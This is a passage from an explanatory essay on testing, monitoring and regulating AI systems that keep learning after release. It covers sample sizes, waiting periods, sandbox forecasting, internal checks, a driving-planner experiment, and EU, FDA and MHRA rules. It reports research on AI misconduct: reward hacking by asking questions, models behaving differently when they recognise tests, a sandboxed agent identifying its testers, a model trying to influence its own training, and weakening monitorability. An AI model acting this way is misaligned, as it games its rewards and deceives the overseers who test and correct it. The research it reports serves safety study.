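They reply to people who consider frozen systems safer that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. This argument is convincing for faults that the reward measures, because faster learning shortens the time to a correction. If the warehouse gets a slippery new floor and the cart loses reward whenever it slides, a cart that adapts within 1,000 drives may correct itself before anyone reports the problem. A frozen cart keeps sliding until somebody notices and retrains it.

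The reply is weaker for faults that the reward misses or encourages. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits raised its reward, so more learning strengthened the habit, and people had to find it. Lyft's results don't settle this either, because revenue and pickup times are things the company already measured.

Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining by engineers is also a form of continual learning, but they object that it limits updates to the times and directions that people think of. However, a person who decides when a system changes also has a chance to test the change first, so this limit is part of what the Oxford post argues for preserving.

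### Faster repairs, more witnesses and tested snapshots

A system that learns bad behaviour quickly may unlearn it quickly too. The LessWrong post lists this among the possible benefits of continual learning. When an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could retrain it promptly instead of adding another line to its instructions. However, according to the post, a method that teaches skills well may not teach conduct as well.

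In the timing model, detection takes most of the time. If detection takes five days and repair takes one, cutting repair to an hour reduces the total from six days to about five. The developer also has to remove whatever taught the behaviour, as Cursor did by changing Composer's reward, or further training will bring it back.

User reports can shorten detection. If one in 20 people who encounter the fault reports it, the company receives five reports a day in addition to the one case its inspectors see, so it collects its five cases in 20 hours instead of five days. As the Composer and GPT-4o cases showed, this helps only with faults that users notice and dislike.

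Developers could also let a system learn continually but release only tested snapshots of it. The LessWrong post describes this as plausible for the most adaptable agents, which companies might keep mostly to themselves and a few trusted partners. The public would get a new frozen version as often as the company could test one. Faster learning would make each version differ more from the last, but no version would change after it was tested.

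Competition could undermine this arrangement by pushing companies to release their own agents that learn without limits, if openly available ones turn out to be much more capable. Heavy internal use before release could also undermine it, because the company would still have to catch faults in time, and its own staff and computers would be affected first.

### How long developers test

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. Two years later they had only days with some new models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" came from a tester. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a cut from months to days, but both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they aren't independent evidence.

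METR, the independent evaluation organisation, had a similar experience that year with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR tested the models in a relatively short time, gave them only simple software for using tools, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It added that testing before release is not enough on its own to manage the risks.

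A six-month test like GPT-4's would no longer fit between OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released a model in July 2026 and two successors by November, so a six-month test of the first model started in July would still have been running when both successors appeared.

Public release dates also don't show when a company began using a model internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could replace the company's researchers, while two other Claude models scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. It was only about a month ahead on a general index of ability, so Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for particular internal tasks. A company can use such a model heavily for months without ever releasing it.

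Outside reviewers can take longer than a developer's own testers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the earlier models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

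### Progress at twice the pace

Testers also have less time if the models improve faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, models improve as much during a six-week review as they previously did in 12 weeks.

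The estimate is uncertain because it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

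The result surprised even specialists. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so measurement may fall further behind. An abrupt jump of the kind Byrnes forecasts would leave reviewers even less time to find and correct a fault.

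### A wait of 14, 60 or 90 days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability to give work on preventing risks time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed principles for legislation, while still opposing a pause in AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One of the principles is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

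Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the competitive and financial pressure on the company.

Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says it helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests extra time can be useful, although these problems were in the company's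 systems rather than in a model's behaviour, and some would presumably have been found anyway.

The timing model gives a rough idea of what each wait could reveal. The proposal forbids only one use of a new model, so people could still use it for other work and collect evidence. If they inspect 10,000 uses a day and need five cases, they would on average find faults at least this common:

| Wait | Rarest fault they would find |
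|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 use in 28,000 |
| 60 days | 1 use in 120,000 |
| 90 days | 1 use in 180,000 |

The longer waits would find rarer faults, but none of them would reliably reveal one that occurs once in a million uses.

The mathematician Olle Häggström regards all these periods as far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape its makers' control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days. Six of the longer waits that Amodei wants from legislation would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström criticises Anthropic for not adopting these longer waits on its own.

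This calculation assumes that nothing people learn during a wait makes them change course. A wait helps people correct a fault only if somebody can finish an investigation before it ends. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so it would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

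## Testing and regulating systems that keep learning

A 60-day waiting period gives investigators time to study a finished model. A product that changes every five hours would go through 288 versions in that time, and its developer would have to decide how thoroughly to test each one.

### 30,000 trials for every update

Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a fault appears in less than a share p of uses. They run n trials and see no failures. If the true share were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and they need this chance to be at most 5 percent:

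(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Testers need 30,000 trials without a fault to show that the fault occurs less than once in 10,000 trials. If the system updates every five hours, or 4.8 times a day, repeating the test after each update takes 144,000 trials a day.

Good versions will often fail this test, because one failure in any trial is enough to fail it. A version with a fault rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, fails 78 percent of the time. A version needs a fault rate of about 1 in 285,000 to pass nine times out of ten. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need about 47,000 trials.

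Software has to do most of this work. If a person took two minutes to read each result, reading 144,000 results a day would take 600 people working eight hours each. At an assumed cost of one cent per answer, automatic testing would cost $1,440 a day, which many companies could afford. For an agent whose tasks cost a dollar each, it would cost $144,000 a day. If each task also took an hour, finishing 30,000 of them within five hours would require running 6,000 copies of the agent at once, and the results would arrive just as the next version was due.

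The software that judges the results also makes mistakes. If it misses half the faults, testers need twice as many trials. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, people must check 300 false alarms for every update.

The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping early can save a lot of testing on bad versions of a system, since a fault that occurs once in 100 uses will show up after about 100 trials. It can't save much on a good version, because ruling out a rare fault requires more trials without a failure.

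The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests two cheaper checks. One uses a small classifier to monitor a model's internal activity while people use it, which can work about as well as a language model at a fraction of the cost. The other tests whether related situations get related answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, and testers can check this even after the laws change. Nobody had applied either method to continual learning at the time of the talk, and neither is likely to be enough alone.

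### Models that recognise tests

The 3/p formula assumes that the system behaves in trials as it does in real use. Automation can supply more trials, but it can't make this assumption true. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognise a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Monitoring models in real use is also getting harder, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

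Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen compared how well OpenAI agents working on long tasks responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

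A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured.

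A system that keeps learning may change the gap between tests and real use with each update, so developers would have to measure the gap repeatedly, not just once, to correct for it. OpenAI has started to track this gap directly.

### Testing how a system learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update, especially if it learns separately for each user. They propose that testers study before release how the system changes as it learns, and then forecast how each released copy will change.

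The first stage uses a sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of the system learn over many sessions. Testers can write the inputs, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. The copies learn from feedback as they would after release. At regular intervals, the testers switch learning off, run ordinary tests and record the results.

These records show what behaviour the system can develop. Testers can use them to estimate how often normal use leads to something harmful and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

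The records also provide training data for a forecasting program. Each example contains the system's state at one moment, what it experienced next and how it behaved afterwards. Once the system is in use, the program estimates how a particular copy will change and how certain that estimate is. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they point to a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

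Ruling out rare faults takes many trials, even in a sandbox. Suppose a company wants to give 100,000 customers an assistant that learns separately for each of them. It runs 200 copies through a simulated month, and none goes wrong. By the same rule, the company can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 3/200, or 1.5 percent, of assistants will go wrong, which could still mean 1,500 customers. Showing that the share is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 simulated months. Each check also has to be short, because running 30,000 trials on each of 200 copies every day for a month would take 180 million trials.

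Faster learning shortens the simulations that testers need to run, because a system might change after 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. But testers also have to check the system at shorter intervals.

The simulation also has to be realistic. Cursor trains Composer on real programmers partly because they are hard to simulate. A capable agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite precautions. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system might explore differently once it knows it is being tested.

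A system could also try to influence its own training. During reinforcement learning, an internal model at OpenAI sometimes considered how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it asked for a negative reward or for its output to be excluded from training. Some of these choices look well-intentioned, but a copy that reasons this way in a sandbox may not learn as it would with real users.

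### Two limits on forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that better simulation might not remove. The first is chaos, the sensitivity to small differences that makes long-range weather forecasts fail. Suppose two copies of a system differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour, and the difference doubles every ten conversations. After 100 conversations, the difference is about 1. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 conversations.

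The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. For example, an assistant that has saved notes about being brief may retrieve them, write short answers and save more notes in favour of brevity. If all the copies in the sandbox start in similar conditions, they may all settle into the same harmless pattern, and the testers will never see the others, which an attacker could look for.

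A test can demonstrate chaos with one pair of copies that drift apart, and it can show that a new pattern exists with one copy that settles into it. But it can't rule out either problem elsewhere, however many copies behave well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible for current systems but have not measured how common they are. They suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. For example, an update rule could make differences between copies shrink over time. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, to keep it within the period for which forecasts are reliable, or pause its learning when the forecasts become uncertain. They concede that developers may not choose such designs voluntarily.

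### Limits, logs and smaller releases

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from the version testers examined, and automatically retesting it if it exceeds the limit. Developers already use a measure of distance, the KL term, to restrain a model during training on human preferences. But an average distance can hide an important change. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the system goes from refusing such requests 99 percent of the time to refusing them 1 percent of the time. The shift from refusing to complying alone adds 4.5 to the KL term for those requests, but only 0.00045 to the average across all requests. If the system also starts 60 percent of its answers with "Sure" instead of 50 percent, that harmless change adds 0.02 to the average, about 45 times as much.

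A useful limit on change therefore needs separate measurements for the behaviour that matters most. Change also has to be measured from the tested version, because 100 small updates can add up to a large change.

Logs of what a system has learned help people investigate a fault. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to a particular reward because it could examine the datasets involved. But a Composer update combines billions of tokens, so even a complete log wouldn't show which tokens caused a change.

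Rolling back to an earlier version has worked in practice, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about 24 hours once it knew there was a problem. Pausing learning is less disruptive because users keep the improvements they already have. It also gives testers a fixed system to examine, but it leaves any existing fault in place.

Companies also try updates on a few users first, as Lyft and OpenAI did. This can reveal common faults, but a five-hour cycle is too short to find rare ones reliably. If a product has a million uses a day and 1 percent of them go to the new version, that version gets about 2,100 uses before the next update. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has an 81 percent chance of not appearing in that time. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30,000 uses, which would take three days to collect.

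### Checks inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. If researchers knew which 50 features of a model's activity produced its refusals, they could check those after every update instead of testing thousands of prompts. They might also see a mechanism weaken before the model's answers changed.

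Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o offers some evidence that monitoring a model's internals can reveal misalignment earlier than testing its behaviour. The internal pattern they linked to misalignment grew stronger before their behavioural test detected a problem. But they had found that pattern by studying models that were already misaligned, and a different fault could involve a pattern nobody has identified. Current methods also describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track how a mechanism changes during training.

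Internal checks would be especially useful for a model that recognises tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model might appear harmless during a test and behave differently after release. It expects more capable models to conceal this better.

### Updates that made driving worse

A developer might instead freeze the parts of a system that produce safe behaviour and let only the other parts learn. Nobody knows how to divide a language model cleanly this way, but an experiment on driving software tested a simple version of the idea.

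Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, studied planners, programs that choose a car's path from the positions of the road and other traffic. They treated one trained version of each of two planners as the version in service. They then updated it on recordings of real driving from seven groups of traffic scenes, one group after another, using four methods:

- changing all the weights
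- freezing the original weights and training small added networks called adapters
- training adapters while replaying some examples from earlier groups
- training adapters while removing the part of each update most likely to disturb what earlier groups had taught

Each version went through two tests. The open-loop test compared the planner's intended path with the recorded one. In the closed-loop test, the planner drove for 20 simulated seconds, so any mistake affected the situation it faced next. The table gives closed-loop scores from the main run, and higher scores are better.

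| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| In service, before updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All weights changed | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with protected directions | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Two versions of Diffusion Planner scored slightly higher than the original, but the differences were well within the margin of error. No method measurably improved on the deployed planner across 24 runs, including runs with a second random seed and with the groups in reverse order. On a larger set of 720 scenes, all eight final versions from the main run scored worse than the originals.

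Freezing the original weights did not protect the planners' behaviour. Diffusion Planner's adapters had less than 1 percent as many weights as the planner, yet training only the adapters made it fail 28 of the 48 scenes it had previously passed, compared with 14 when all its weights changed. Replaying old examples reduced the failures to one. The order of experience also mattered a great deal, as adapters alone scored 0.776 in the reverse order instead of 0.318.

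The open-loop test, which is easier to run, would have misled the developer. In 6 of 12 runs, PlanTF's final version did better than the original on that test, but it did worse on the closed-loop test in all 12. A common measure of forgetting also failed to show the damage, because it compares the final version with the version that had just learned each group, and much of the loss had already happened by then. Li and colleagues therefore compare every update with the deployed version and count the scenes the update no longer passes.

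The experiment is a limited guide to products that learn in use. Li and colleagues rearranged existing recordings into a sequence, and the planners learned by imitating drivers, not from rewards. In one group, the training scenes came from car parks, while most of the test scenes showed passengers getting in or out. Cursor, by contrast, measured improvements in Composer with real users. Updates can help, but a developer can't assume that more recent data will make a system better.

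Some changes don't need to involve the weights. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out that an assistant should remember a user's preference, follow a new company policy and keep the abilities that testers have already checked. They argue against using weight changes for all three. A company can instead put the new policy in a document that the assistant looks up, and can inspect or replace that document.

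### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Product regulators usually assume that manufacturers sell what they tested. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess whether each system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it and again after a substantial modification.

The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the change and its effect on performance in the original assessment. A provider could state, for example, that its hiring software will adjust its scores every month within certain limits on accuracy and bias. If the software moved outside those limits, the exception would no longer apply. Providers also have to guard against feedback loops, in which a system learns from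 its own biased output.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority over these plans in 2022. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one. In 2023 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts agreed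 on five principles for such plans. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) presents these principles as a response to devices that retrain in batches or continuously.

Such a plan suits a device with a narrow job. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a program that detects strokes on brain scans. To show that the program misses fewer than 5 percent of strokes, the manufacturer needs about 60 scans of strokes without a miss, or more if it allows some misses. It can repeat that test after each update. A general assistant can fail in far more ways, and some important failures are much rarer. Its developer can describe in advance how the assistant will learn, but not everything that users will teach it.

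### Learner plates for medical AI

The UK is considering going further. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (MHRA, 2026) summarises an independent commission's September recommendations to the MHRA, the country's medicines and medical devices regulator. New AI models would first receive a limited authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and would work under close supervision until they had proved safe and effective in practice. The commission also wants devices monitored for as long as they are in use, and stronger powers for the regulator.

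The commission argues that identifying and checking every change to an adaptive device before sale will become impractical, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It therefore wants the MHRA to authorise some changes in advance. During a supervised stage, only health providers with enough experience of AI would use the device, and the evidence they gathered would support full authorisation. This is a staged release in which an outside authority decides when to expand use. The government had yet to respond when the recommendations came out, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

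Britain has already tried out parts of this system. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes a workshop on frequently updated devices, where retraining or new data can have effects that are hard to trace. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes how the same programme applied change control plans to a tool based on a language model. These exercises tested the procedure but don't show whether it would make patients safer.

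The law firm Mills & Reeve reported in June 2026 that draft British legislation includes rules on change control plans. Manufacturers want more detail, and their trade association, ABHI, complains that British guidance offers no practical criteria for the difference between a locked system and one that keeps learning.

### What triggers another test

Chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside these rules, but the AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind them. Developers can show they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For the most powerful models, the code requires lighter tests at trigger points that each company sets in advance, based for example on time, training computation or the number of people with access.

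The code requires a company to do a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The company must update the assessment if there is good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, new tools or further training that materially changes the model. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the updated assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

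The word "materially" is hard to apply to a product that learns continually. A single five-hour update may change very little, but there are about 880 of them in six months. The code doesn't specify how many small updates add up to a material change.

Companies have used similar triggers in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective computation, a measure that takes account of better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models and smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

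The time limits in these policies catch gradual change, but twice as much change can occur between tests at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

The other triggers mainly concern what a model can do, so they could miss a change in how it tends to behave, which may take very little training. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, but the training used far too little computation to reach a fourfold threshold and brought no obvious gain in ability.
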